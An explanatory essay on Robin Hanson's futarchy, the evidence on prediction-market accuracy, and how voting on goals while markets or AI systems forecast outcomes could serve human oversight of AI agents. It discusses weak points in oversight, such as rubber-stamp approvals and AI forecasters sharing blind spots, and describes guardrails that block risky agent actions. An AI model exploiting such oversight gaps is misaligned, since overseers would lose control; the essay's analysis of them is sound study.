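# Futarchy as a model for AI oversight: people set the goals, markets or AI systems forecast the results

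## What futarchy is and how a bet can judge a policy

Futarchy is a proposed form of government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets decide which policies would achieve them. The economist Robin Hanson set it out in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000). Elected representatives would define national welfare and how to measure it afterwards, and speculators would bet their own money on which laws would raise it.

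People who oversee AI systems face the same kind of problem. Suppose an AI agent proposes to rearrange a hospital's supply orders, and a manager has to approve the plan. She knows she wants stocked wards at a tolerable cost, but she can't foresee whether the plan will achieve that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a person in her position may approve an action without enough context to evaluate its consequences. It says a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome, and that approval without these is largely a formality. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) asks how humans can keep meaningful oversight of systems that may exceed them in speed, scale or expertise. Researchers have proposed methods called "scalable oversight", but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated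 AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Futarchy is one way to split the manager's job. She keeps the choice of goal but hands the forecasting to others and pays them according to their accuracy. The explanation below starts with a single bet and builds up to how such payments could be used to judge a plan.

### From a bet to a decision

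In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay according to a later event, and the prices can serve as forecasts. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of $0.30 can be read as a 30% chance that it will happen (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021, *Securities Based Decision Markets*). Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain ten cents on each contract bought at that price, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts it at 20% sells, which pushes the price down.

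The issuer of the contracts need not take any risk. Hanson's 2007 version of the futarchy paper describes a bank that accepts $1 for a pair of contracts, one paying $1 if the Democrats win an election and the other paying $1 if they do not. Exactly one of the two will pay, so the bank always breaks even, and traders can exchange each contract separately at whatever price they agree on. Reading that price as a probability involves some idealisation. For instance, a dollar may be worth more to traders in one outcome than in the other, which would distort the price. Wang and Pfeiffer report that researchers have discussed such caveats and do not regard them as critical for typical uses.

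The same method works for quantities. If *x* is a party's share of the vote, a contract that pays $*x* should trade near traders' expected value of *x*, written E[*x*]. This is the average of the possible shares, weighted by how likely traders think each one is. Futarchy needs this kind of contract because welfare is a matter of degree.

In a conditional market, trades stand only if a stated condition is met. If it isn't, the exchange cancels every trade and each side gets back what it put in. Hanson calls these "called-off bets". Writing before the 2008 US presidential election, he imagined a market on a Democratic victory in which trades would stand only if Hillary Clinton became the nominee. Traders in that market can ignore every future in which the party picks someone else, because their trades would be cancelled. A price of $0.60 therefore means that traders expect the Democrats to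 win in about 60% of the futures in which Clinton is the nominee. This is a conditional probability, written p(D|C), meaning the probability of D (a Democratic victory) given C (Clinton's nomination).

Traders can get the same number without refunds by exchanging the contract "pays $1 if Clinton is the nominee and the Democrats win" for a fraction of the contract "pays $1 if Clinton is the nominee". If the first is worth $0.30 and the second $0.50, the fraction is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. This is p(D and C)/p(C), the definition of p(D|C), the probability that the Democrats win if Clinton is the nominee.

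Markets of this sort have run with real money. In 1996 the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa, let people trade on each party's share of the presidential vote conditional on who became the Republican nominee. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) uses those prices to show what a party could have learned from them. According to Hanson, the prices suggested that Bob Dole, the eventual nominee, was a weak choice, because traders always expected some other candidate to win a larger share against Bill Clinton. The Republicans nominated Dole anyway, and no rule required them to follow the prices.

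A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, together with a rule for turning their prices into a choice. The simplest rule, which Wang and Pfeiffer call the MAX rule, is to take the option with the highest predicted chance of the desired outcome. The options and outcomes can be almost anything that someone can later verify. Hanson's lecture slides, *Conditional Markets*, pair moving US troops with deaths in war, dismissing a chief executive with the company's stock price, and a rise in interest rates with unemployment.

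### The rule of futarchy and a worked trade

Futarchy is a decision market with the power to make law. Let *W* be the welfare measure, scaled to fall between 0 and 1. Let N be a proposed new policy and Q the status quo. One conditional market trades contracts that pay *W* if N passes, and its price estimates E[*W*|N], expected welfare under the new policy. A second market does the same for the status quo and estimates E[*W*|Q]. The basic rule is to adopt N when E[*W*|N] is clearly higher than E[*W*|Q], and otherwise to keep Q.

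"Clearly" needs a definition because prices also move for reasons unrelated to policy. Hanson's examples of conservative settings include a gap of at least twice the bid-ask spread in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. The bid-ask spread is the difference between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. The fuller version of the rule also has a veto market, which blocks a policy if traders clearly expect it to lower welfare as the country will define it after a delay, say a year. The delay gives legislators a chance to fix a faulty definition of welfare before it does harm.

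Suppose the price is 0.62 in the market for the policy and 0.58 in the market for the status quo, a gap of 0.04. If the spread in each market is 0.01, the threshold is 0.02 and the policy becomes law, provided the gap lasts and no veto market blocks it. If the spread in each market is 0.03, the threshold rises to 0.06 and the status quo stays in place.

Now take one trader. Earlier in the trading period, when the price in the market for the policy stood at 0.60, she bought 100 units for $60. Each unit pays *W* dollars at settlement, the later finding of the measure's actual value. Three of the ways her trade can end are these:

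| What happens | She receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The policy passes and *W* turns out to be 0.65 | $65 | +$5 |
| The policy passes and *W* turns out to be 0.50 | $50 | −$10 |
| The policy fails | $60, as a refund | $0 |

The person who sold her the units loses $5 in the first case and gains $10 in the second.

What the refund does for the forecast shows up in a line of algebra. Write *q* for the chance that the policy passes and *m* for the value of *W* that she expects if it does. Her expected gain is

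*q* × 100 × (*m* − 0.60),

since the branch in which the policy fails adds nothing. The chance of passage makes the expected gain larger or smaller, but it can't turn a good bet into a bad one. If she expects *W* to exceed 0.60 under the policy she should buy, and if she expects less she should sell, whether she thinks the policy is nearly certain to pass or a long shot. Traders who reason this way push the price towards their shared estimate of welfare under the policy, and someone who has no view about the politics can still profit from knowing about the consequences.

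The algebra assumes that the trader cares only about her expected winnings on the contract and that her purchases do not change the decision. When *q* is close to zero, the expected gain is too, so there is little reward for studying a proposal that everyone expects to fail. Hanson concedes this weakness but replies that every known political system has a similar problem.

Only one of the two forecasts can be checked against the outcome. Once the policy passes, the exchange refunds every trade in the market for the status quo. The 0.58 forecast is never tested, because nobody observes what *W* would have been without the policy. *W* turns out to be 0.65, so the 0.62 forecast was a little low. The gap between the two prices also may not equal the policy's effect, because traders may treat the policy's passage as evidence about the conditions in which it passed.

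Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives an example in *An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014). A country measures success by its GDP in ten years and is considering a bank bailout. Each token pays $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP. Over two weeks, the "yes" token averages $24.94 and the "no" token $26.20. Because the "no" price is higher, the government does not bail out the banks, and the exchange reverses every trade in "yes". Buterin writes that holders of "no" collect $26.20 per token after ten years, but this is right only if GDP is exactly $26.2 trillion. If GDP is $25 trillion, they collect $25 per token, and anyone who paid the average price loses $1.20 on each.

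Because these bets tie up money for ten years, Hanson would have traders stake an asset that earns a return, such as shares in a broad stock index fund or inflation-indexed government bonds. If the measuring agencies eventually put national welfare at 0.127, each welfare contract becomes 0.127 of an index fund share. Since every payout depends on the number these agencies publish, Hanson suggests having several of them collect similar data independently and taking the median, so that corrupting one would achieve little.

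### Where the idea came from

Hanson dates decision markets to 25 April 1996, when he posted a short web page, *Policy Markets*. Its example used two bets on whether the United States would go to war. One would be called off unless Bill Clinton won re-election, and the other would be called off if he did win. Voters could compare the two prices to see whether traders thought war more likely under Clinton. By 1999 he was using the present name, in an article called "Decision Markets".

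Looking back after thirty years in *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson describes his invention as a simple combination of two older ideas: speculative markets are good at pooling what scattered people know, and information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. Most people who wrote about prediction markets at the time, including Hanson at first, had in mind the topics of newspaper commentary, such as who would win an election. He came to think that forecasts of what each available choice would lead to would be far more valuable.

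The first futarchy paper followed in September 2000. It applied decision markets to national government and addressed thirty-one design issues, most of them objections. The October 2007 version addressed thirty-three. In a footnote to that version, Hanson said he had chosen the name "for no particular reason". The *Journal of Political Philosophy* published the paper in February 2013. Hanson's undated online manifesto, *Futarchy*, calls the scheme an "as yet untried form of government". No nation has tried it, but by 2026 Hanson had reported that some organisations had begun trials of decision markets.

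### Matching the parts to AI oversight

Set beside the manager and her AI agent, futarchy's parts find counterparts fairly easily.

| Job | In futarchy | In AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what counts as success | Voters and their representatives | Goal-setters: whoever chooses the measure and the weights inside it |
| Express success as a number | The welfare measure | The AI system's objective |
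| Forecast the result of each option | Speculators | AI forecasters |
| Find out what actually happened | Measuring agencies | Whoever checks the results |

The arrangement in the third row already partly exists. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a study of AI trading agents, describes an experiment in which six leading language models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi, a US prediction-market exchange, for 57 days. An overseer could also use a scoring rule instead of a market. A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster based on how the forecast compares with what happened, and a "proper" one gives the forecaster its highest expected payment for reporting exactly what it believes. Wang and Pfeiffer explain that such rules are mathematically equivalent to the pricing formulas of automated prediction markets, so a single AI forecaster could in principle have the same incentive as a trader in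 one of those markets.

Still, the match is an analogy and needs testing. The programmer Jeff Kaufman used it as a warning in *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* (2015). In both schemes, he wrote, people write down what they value and hand those written values to "an indifferent optimizer", and he was puzzled that the people who feared this in AI often favoured it in government. On his reading, both schemes would go wrong at the second row of the table.

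The other rows also have gaps. Hanson's speculators are many separate people who lose their own savings when they are wrong, and who drop out if they are wrong often enough. An AI forecaster might be one model running in a thousand copies that share blind spots, with nothing at stake except a score its developer assigns. A statistical agency has years to measure a nation's welfare, while whoever checks an AI agent's work may have to judge hundreds of results in a day. Hanson also wants the agencies that measure welfare to be independent of the institutions that policy affects. In AI oversight, a single company could set the objective, train the forecaster and check the results, and it might well use the same model to forecast and to check.

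## Hanson's case for voting on values and betting on beliefs

In an election, voters say what they want from government and judge which candidates know how to get it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as a system for aggregating values joined to a system for aggregating information. He thinks democracy handles information badly, and he wants to replace only that part.

Hanson's case for futarchy rests on three assumptions: that democracies fail largely because they don't gather enough of the available information, that speculative markets are the best known general institutions for gathering it, and that people can tell afterwards, at least roughly, whether a nation has done well. He argues, as an engineer would, that an idea with a 5% chance of success is worth working on if success would pay thirty times the cost of trying, since the expected payoff is then one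 and a half times the cost. The evidence therefore only has to justify building prototypes, not show that futarchy would work.

### Whether democracies fail for lack of information

Hanson is concerned with governments adopting policies that hurt most voters when someone knew, or could have found out, that they would. Voters would have rejected these policies had they all known this. He cites surveys in which only 29% of US adults could name their member of Congress and 24% could identify the First Amendment. Economists and the public also disagree in consistent directions, and better-educated people tend to lean towards the economists. He argues that policy on tariffs and immigration is often closer to public opinion than to expert advice.

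Hanson admits that voters' ignorance alone need not produce bad policy. Random mistakes cancel out in a large electorate, and a voter who knows nothing about tariffs can still vote against a government if her life got worse under it. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found that US public opinion was coherent and responded to new information on most domestic matters. But Hanson argues that voters don't seem to vote very selfishly, so they need to know about a policy's wider consequences. He also doubts that their mistakes are random, because people often know what the experts think and disagree anyway.

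It is harder to show that voters' ignorance makes nations fail. Hanson points to the huge differences in growth between countries over two centuries and attributes an important but unspecified fraction of them to policies that relevant experts knew were bad. A government may also keep a policy it knows is harmful because a powerful group profits from it, and better forecasts would do little about that. Even so, Hanson argues, futarchy could be attractive if it didn't make such problems worse. A government that now buys off people who could overthrow it might instead give the outcomes they favour extra weight in the welfare measure.

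### Whether markets gather information best

People who correct a wrong price make money and people who are often wrong drop out, so a market can forecast well even if its traders are, on average, quite biased. In studies of election markets that Hanson cites, traders tended to expect their favourite candidate to win, but the traders whose standing offers set the price made a sixth as many errors as the rest and invested twice as much. Laboratory markets pool information well even with four people trading $4 over four minutes, but they can fail to do so when the information is complicated and nobody gains by revealing their piece of it.

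Hanson says that, for policy, markets should be compared with other institutions facing the same problem. His best-known figure comes from Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz, who found that betting markets were closer than major national polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, or 76%. At Hewlett-Packard, betting markets beat the official forecasts of printer sales 6 times out of 8. The percentage is similar, but the evidence is much weaker, because a fair coin tossed eight times comes up heads six or more times in about one try in seven. Hanson also cites orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts. He concedes that no study had directly compared markets with academic-style institutions, which is a serious gap because handing more decisions to experts is an obvious alternative to futarchy.

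The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005) that the comparison with polls is flawed, because a poll measures how people would vote today, while a market forecasts the result. A trader who sees a 20-point lead in May can allow for the fact that early leads usually shrink. A fair comparison would use a forecast made from the poll.

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, ran that contest for the Iowa market in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each of the last 200 days of a campaign, they used elections since 1952 to estimate how polls on that day had translated into votes:

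projected vote − 50 = α + β × (poll share − 50).

α corrects for any tendency of polls to understate support for the party in power, and β is the share of a lead that usually survives. At the start of the 200 days, β was below 0.4. If β were 0.4 and α were zero, a party polling at 60% would be projected to win 54%. Each projection used only elections that had already taken place.

The market did as well against raw polls as its supporters had reported. It missed by an average of 2.41 percentage points, compared with 4.46 for the polls, and was closer 75% of the time. But the projections were more accurate than the market's vote-share prices in three of the five elections, and the chances of victory that Erikson and Wlezien calculated from them beat the market's in all four elections where traders could bet on the winner.

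Several later studies don't answer Gelman's point, because they also compare markets with polls and not with the established forecasting models built on polls. *Prediction market accuracy in the long run*, by Berg, Nelson and Rietz, found that the Iowa market was closer to the result than 74% of 964 polls. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?*, by Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025), judged Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, superior to polling in 2024. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias offered a better defence of markets, which is that if good poll-based forecasts are public, traders can bet on them and correct the price. That may well happen when the stakes are high enough, but it apparently hadn't at Iowa, where nobody could invest more than $500.

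### What the larger markets of 2024 and after have shown

The 2024 election allowed a fairer test, with much more money involved. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared exchanges with the leading poll-based models using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

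| Contests in 2024 | Kalshi | Polymarket | Poll-based models |
|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.241 to 0.252 |
| Seven battleground states | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.213 to 0.230 |
| Nineteen Senate races | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 to 0.108 |
| Twenty-four House districts | 0.241 | 0.229 (sixteen districts) | 0.192 |

The top row isn't decisive because it describes a single event. The large exchanges put Donald Trump's chances at 57 to 60%, the models put them at 50 to 51%, and he won. If he had lost, a steady forecast of 58% would have scored 0.336 and the models would have come out ahead. The seven battleground states add less evidence than seven independent events would, since Trump won all of them.

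The model forecast the House races better than the market did. All twenty-four Kalshi contracts together drew only $236,000 over six days. Crane and Strumpf say this is too little evidence to tell whether the market did worse because of thin trading or because it had a bad week. A market on a change to licensing law would probably attract trading closer to that of a House race than a presidential race. Hanson expects more trading, because a market that controls policy would attract people with an interest in the result, and then speculators hoping to profit from them.

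Clinton and Huang (2025) reach a less favorable conclusion in *Prediction Markets?*. They studied more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the same campaign and found that 93% of those on PredictIt, a small exchange with tight betting limits, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Crane and Strumpf rank the exchanges in nearly the opposite order, probably in part because they compare errors on matched contests, while Clinton and Huang count markets of every size. Clinton and Huang also found that identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges, which matters because futarchy bases decisions on price differences. Over the final month, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's for the same event. A gap of that size between two welfare markets could easily reflect who happened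 to be trading in each.

Prices can also err in a consistent direction. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes across 353 million trades and found that political prices are generally too close to 50%. For example, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it settles has about an 83% chance of paying out, not the 70% its price implies. If this bias affected both of futarchy's markets equally, the better option would still have the higher price, but the gap would shrink and some good proposals would miss the threshold. If it affected one market more than the other, the worse option could have the higher price.

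Accurate forecasts are also of little use if they don't address questions that matter to a decision. According to an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026), whose author runs an AI forecasting company, about 90% of the trading on Kalshi is on sports. He picked out 6,797 markets that might help somebody make a decision, from roughly 194,000 on Kalshi and Polymarket. Trading in these peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and has not grown since, and their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. Many of the policy forecasts were good, but he saw little sign that anyone used them.

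Futarchy would stop governments from ignoring market forecasts, because its prices would be binding, but it does less about traders' preferences for certain kinds of questions. In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* why big, probably accurate markets had not changed society much. One of his guesses was that the questions people argue about are long-term, conditional or hard to settle. Futarchy's contracts would be conditional and could take decades to settle, so markets' success at forecasting elections is only indirect evidence that these contracts would forecast well.

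### Whether people can judge a nation's success

Hanson supports the remaining assumption by pointing out that people already make such judgments. Nearly everyone would agree that Swedes are on average more satisfied with their lives than Ethiopians, though they would struggle to tell a particular Ethiopian what to have for lunch. Economists go further and recommend policies because statistical studies link them to higher gross domestic product (GDP). Hanson thinks these economists should accept advice from markets on the same basis, since speculators can read the studies too and probably have a reason if they bet against one.

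Telling Sweden from Ethiopia is much easier than detecting the effect of one law, but settling the bets doesn't require detecting that effect. The agencies only have to publish the nation's total score, and traders have already bet on how far the law would move it. Random error in the score makes each bet riskier without favouring either side. Errors that a policy can push in one direction do more damage, and Hanson proposes safeguards against them.

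He calls the score "GDP+". In its simplest form it is an average of the square root of GDP over all future years, with each year counting a few percent less than the one before:

*W* = *w*₁√GDP₁ + *w*₂√GDP₂ + *w*₃√GDP₃ + …

where the weights *w* shrink year by year. The square root makes an extra dollar count for less in a rich year than in a poor one. Leave the discount aside and compare two countries over two years. One has a GDP of 100 in both years, so its square roots are 10 and 10. The other has 64 and then 144, which gives 8 and 12. Both average 10, although the second country produced 4% more in total. If legislators apply the square root to each region or income group separately and add up the results, the same arithmetic favours an even distribution.

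No agency could finish a sum over endless future years, so Hanson suggests averaging welfare over the next twenty years and adding a term for welfare as the country will officially define it at the end of that period. Legislators could then add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality, cultural achievement and happiness. Gelman warned that opponents of a government might call themselves unhappy in a survey to make a political point, and Hanson agreed in a reply under the post. He had suggested GDP "just as a place to start".

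Some of the hardest choices are about how much each person's welfare should count. Hanson tentatively suggests a weight of 10% for any person anywhere and 50% for allies, possible children and likely migrants. Forecasters cannot settle these weights because they are value judgments.

### Firing a chief executive and setting interest rates

Hanson would try the method on smaller decisions before using it to govern a country. A company is a natural starting point because its shares already have a price. He thinks boards, whose members often owe their seats to the chief executive, wait too long to dismiss a bad one. In his example, a firm called OldTek runs two markets in its own shares. Trades in the "leave" market stand only if the chief executive leaves at the end of the quarter, and trades in the "stay" market stand only if he stays. Suppose buyers in the "leave" market bid $52 while sellers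 in the "stay" market ask $50. If the bid stays above the ask for 90% of the quarter's last week, the company's charter requires the board to dismiss him.

A junior employee who knows how badly things are going could buy shares in the "leave" market anonymously, at no risk to his job. The chief executive could trade to defend himself, but only under his own name, so that other traders could allow for his motives.

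A central bank has no share price, so the government would have to write down what it wants the bank to achieve. Hanson's sample formula adds up scores for the next forty quarters. Each quarter's score is GDP growth, minus unemployment, minus inflation, minus the size of the change in each of the three, with the government setting a weight for each part. With every weight set to one, a quarter with 2% growth, 4% unemployment and 2% inflation, in which the figures moved by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 points, would score 2 − 4 − 2 − 0.8, or −4.8. Every week traders would bet on the forty-quarter total in three markets, one for raising interest rates a step, one for lowering them a step and one for leaving them alone. If the "raise" or "lower" price stayed above the "leave alone" price all week, the bank would have to make that change.

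Hanson chose monetary policy because specialists largely agree on what a good result looks like and argue mostly about how to reach it. Under his scheme, they would have to persuade speculators instead of officials. Recent evidence suggests that speculators would be competent judges of the economy. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, found Kalshi's forecasts about as accurate as the consensus of professional forecasters for unemployment and core inflation, and better for headline inflation. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate were roughly as accurate as those of the professionals whom the New York Fed surveys. But predicting what the Federal Reserve will do is a different task from predicting what would follow if it did something else. One small rate change would also have a tiny effect on a ten-year total,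 perhaps smaller than the ordinary fluctuations in the prices.

### Fees, limits and rules inside rules

The national design has to handle price fluctuations and the number of proposals people might make. Hanson gives a margin of twice the bid-ask spread, held over two weeks, as an example of a "clear" price difference for a country's most basic rule. His designs for the company and the central bank require only one week of consistently higher prices.

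The number of proposals has to be limited because everyone whose interests are at stake must monitor them. Market prices don't reflect this burden, since people will already have borne it by the time a proposal passes or fails. Hanson suggests charging a $100,000 fee and having the government pay back ten times that amount if the policy passes. A proposer with a one-in-ten chance of approval would then break even, counting only the money. Gelman objected that the fee would shut many people out, and asked what would happen if two conflicting proposals both did well in the markets. Hanson's simplest answer on conflicts is that the first to reach the threshold becomes law, and traders can then consider whether to replace it with the other.

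Courts could still strike down a policy that violates constitutional rights, and legislators could also give rights violations a large negative weight in the welfare measure. The markets could not approve a policy that substantially changes how the country defines or measures welfare. Legislators, in turn, could not use the measure to dictate particular policies. If they added a term that is large when a certain road exists and zero when it doesn't, traders would have to approve the road, so Hanson would let courts throw out such definitions. The veto market would deal with policies that a later definition condemns.

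Most decisions are too small to have a visible effect on national welfare, so Hanson would use general rules that judge individual decisions by narrower measures. A policy covering all stadiums might affect GDP+ visibly even though no single stadium will. Traders could therefore approve a standing rule to build any stadium that markets expect to raise a narrower measure, such as regional welfare or the stadium's own profits. For defence decisions, the measure could be the chance of deterring or winning a war.

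The same device can loosen strict base rules. If the base rule required a price gap to last a year, traders could use it to approve a faster system that needs only a week, and if a week proved too short, they could go back to the base rule and change it. They could cut a $10 million fee to $10,000 in the same way. Existing laws would stay in force until a market replaced them, so the change need not be sudden.

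Nesting would also suit the hospital manager and her AI agent. She can't judge each supply order by how many patients survive, but she could judge orders by stock levels and cost as long as forecasters expect that rule to serve patients. If they no longer expect it to, she could revisit the rule.

### A slower legislature and the claim of neutrality

Hanson thinks legislatures can be slower and less expert than they are today once markets handle the forecasting. This holds if values change more slowly than beliefs about what policies do, and if judging values takes less expertise than judging those effects. A slow legislature might even be an advantage, since better-informed voters could switch between majorities more often. He leans towards large legislatures whose members serve staggered terms.

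The point about expertise is the weaker one. Someone has to choose the discount rate, the square root and the weight on a possible child, and small changes in any of these could reverse a decision. Hanson expects legislators to compare the choices that an old and a new definition would lead to, and to keep the definition whose mistakes seem easier to tolerate. Legislators would not have to be economists to do this, but they would need economists to work out which choices each definition would lead to.

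Hanson also says the scheme is neutral between left and right. It could produce anything from "an extreme socialism to an extreme minarchy" (a minarchy is a state that does little beyond policing, courts and defence), depending on what legislators ask for and what speculators think would achieve it. Rich speculators could approve laws that hurt the rich, because each has little influence over policy but a good deal over his own winnings, and so does best by betting on what he thinks will happen.

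Kalshi's records give this some support. Crane and Strumpf found that 86% of its election traders in 2024 were men and half were under 30. The money came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, yet 60% of it backed Republicans. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, roughly as expected from where they lived. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their bets were unrelated to local politics.

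Those traders learned within weeks whether they were right. Someone betting on national welfare decades ahead could indulge a political bias for much longer before losing money. For people who fear the influence of the rich, Hanson would allow a cap on how much each person can bring to the market, but this may also give such bias more influence on prices. PredictIt had a cap of $850 per contract in 2016, and registered Republicans there put 58% of their shares on Trump, while registered Democrats put 36%. Crane and Strumpf think the cap kept people who trade for profit from betting enough to set the price.

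## The case for AI forecasters working to goals set by people

A market on a licensing rule or a hospital's supply orders needs traders who will study the question, but few people will spend a day on it to win a few dollars. Vitalik Buterin, who explained futarchy to Ethereum's users in 2014, suggested in February 2025 that AI systems do the studying. His essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* proposes that people supply a small amount of carefully considered judgment, perhaps a few hundred bits of information (a yes-or-no answer is one bit). AI systems would treat that judgment as their objective and compete to make a very large number of decisions that fit it.

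Buterin starts from familiar complaints about voting. One vote rarely changes a result, so few voters think hard about theirs. Some don't vote at all, and others copy an influential person, who ends up with the power that voting was supposed to spread. Buterin wants to keep power spread out while requiring much less work from each voter.

### Why not put one AI in charge

A group could put its members' instructions into one model's prompt and let it control the group's money. Buterin expects many groups to try this and thinks it may work well enough for many purposes. He doubts that it suits institutions that have to last, because people on every side need to see that the rules don't favour anybody. He calls this credible neutrality and gives four tests for it. He thinks a large language model fails all four, but a simple market in which many AIs compete can do much better.

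| Test of neutrality | One AI in charge | Simple rules, with AIs as the players |
|---|---|---|
| The rules favour no particular people or outcomes | Training has built in preferences about both | The rules treat every player alike |
| Anyone can read the rules and check that they are followed | Published weights don't explain the model's choices | The rules are open source, even if the players aren't |
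| The rules are simple | The model contains tens of billions of bits | Short rules leave a designer little room for bias |
| The rules rarely change | A better model arrives every few months | New models join and the rules stay the same |

The comparison favors the market because it sets a model's inner workings against an exchange's written rules. The AIs trading on the exchange would have hidden preferences too. Buterin is counting on those preferences to differ, so that one trader can profit from another's bias. This is plausible for models from rival companies, but less so if the models learned from much the same text.

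He also argues that finding a good answer is often much harder than checking one. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. In futarchy, traders look for the answer, and people only have to measure the result later and revise the measure if somebody games it.

A forecast is harder to check than a finished sudoku, which can be checked at once and with certainty. People can check a forecast only after the outcome is known, and the outcome tests only the option that the group chose. Even then, a single outage is little evidence of whether a forecaster was right to put the chance at 4%. Measuring the result is easier than judging the forecast, which may take hundreds of results.

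### Distilled human judgement

Some questions have no later event that could settle a bet. Buterin's examples include which comments break a forum's rules and how much credit each contributor to a project deserves. For such questions, he describes "distilled human judgement", in which AIs predict what a careful group of people would say.

Suppose an open-source software project wants to divide credit among a million contributions. A jury studies perhaps 100 questions about them. Jurors would struggle to say what percentage of the credit Alice deserves, so the project asks them whether Alice or Bob deserves more, and how many times more. Anyone may submit a list that gives every contribution a share. Most people would use AI to produce their list, but the rules don't require it. The project then adopts the mix of lists that best fits the jury's answers.

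Buterin gives a scoring formula from early trials of the method:

score = Σ [log *x*(B) − log *x*(A) − log *r*]²

Here *x*(A) and *x*(B) are the shares of credit that a list gives to Alice and Bob, and *r* is how many times as much credit a juror thinks Bob deserves. The formula adds up the squared errors over all the jury's answers, so a lower score is better. If a juror says Bob deserves four times as much credit as Alice and the list gives him twice as much, the error is log 2 − log 4, and its square adds 0.48 to the score with natural logarithms. A list that gives him eight times as much is also wrong by a factor of two, so it adds the same amount. A list that gives them equal credit is wrong by a factor of four and adds 1.92.

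In Buterin's demonstration, the question was who deserves credit for defeating Sauron, the villain of *The Lord of the Rings*. The best fit was 0.199 times the list from Anthropic's Claude plus 0.801 times the list from the Chinese model DeepSeek. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. They also divide the reward, so a $1,000 prize would pay $199 to whoever submitted Claude's list and $801 to whoever submitted DeepSeek's. Submitting the same list twice would earn nothing extra, since the two copies would share one weight.

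A mix of two lists can be more accurate than either list alone when they err in opposite directions. Suppose one list gives Alice 10% and Bob 50%, a ratio of 5, another gives them 20% and 30%, a ratio of 1.5, and the jury puts the ratio at 2. Combining one-fifth of the first list with four-fifths of the second gives Alice 18% and Bob 34%, a ratio of about 1.9. The ratio in a mix always falls between the ratios in its parts, so if both lists had put it above 5, no mix could have reached 2. The method can therefore balance the biases of different AIs, but it can't remove a bias that they all share.

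Buterin reports that the winning mix matched the jury better than any single model did. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the method can give all the weight to one model. A harder test would be to hold back some of the jury's answers and see whether the mix predicts them. The result would depend on which questions the jury gets. Jurors who choose their own questions will know more about them, but they may favour friends or leave whole areas unrated. Contributors may also fool the AIs with large amounts of impressive but useless code. To catch this, Buterin would let anyone send a suspicious item to the jury, with a reward if the jury agrees and a penalty if it doesn't.

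A hospital manager could use this method to extend her own judgment by carefully reviewing 100 supply orders and having AIs predict her verdicts on the next 10,000. But an AI that predicts her verdicts perfectly will reproduce her mistakes. If she can't foresee that a cheaper supplier will fail in winter, a system that learns from her approvals won't predict it either. To foresee such failures, she needs forecasts that someone checks against what happened in the wards, which futarchy provides.

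### Buterin's 2026 statements on AI in government

Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that by 2026 Buterin saw limited attention as the core weakness of both democracies and DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that run their rules and funds through software on a blockchain). People have too many decisions to make and too little time. HODL FM reports his view that prediction markets had struggled for the same reason, and that language models now "massively scale human judgement". Yet he called "AI becomes the government" a dystopian idea that yields "slop when AI is weak" and the greatest danger when AI is strong.

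In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin also proposed personal AI agents that would learn from a member's past actions and vote on that member's behalf in a DAO. This summary of his proposal comes from BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a pitch for a rival voting system. BeTrueCore agrees that turnout is low and power is concentrated, but wants members to cast their own votes, protected by cryptography.

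The objection matters here because these agents would move AI from forecasting into goal-setting. In the 2025 essay, a jury or an electorate says what it wants and AIs work out what follows. A personal voting agent has to guess what its owner wants, and if the owner has voted carelessly for years, it will learn from those votes. Something may be lost even when the guesses are good. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) points out that forecasting is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together.

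### A single predictor with no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division of work between people and AI, but with a single predictor, called a Scientist AI, in place of Buterin's market. One part of the system generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would be "non-agentic", meaning it would have no goals to pursue in the world.

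The Scientist AI could be used as a guardrail. When an AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of each kind of harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the risk is higher than people have said they will tolerate. People still supply the values by setting these limits on risk.

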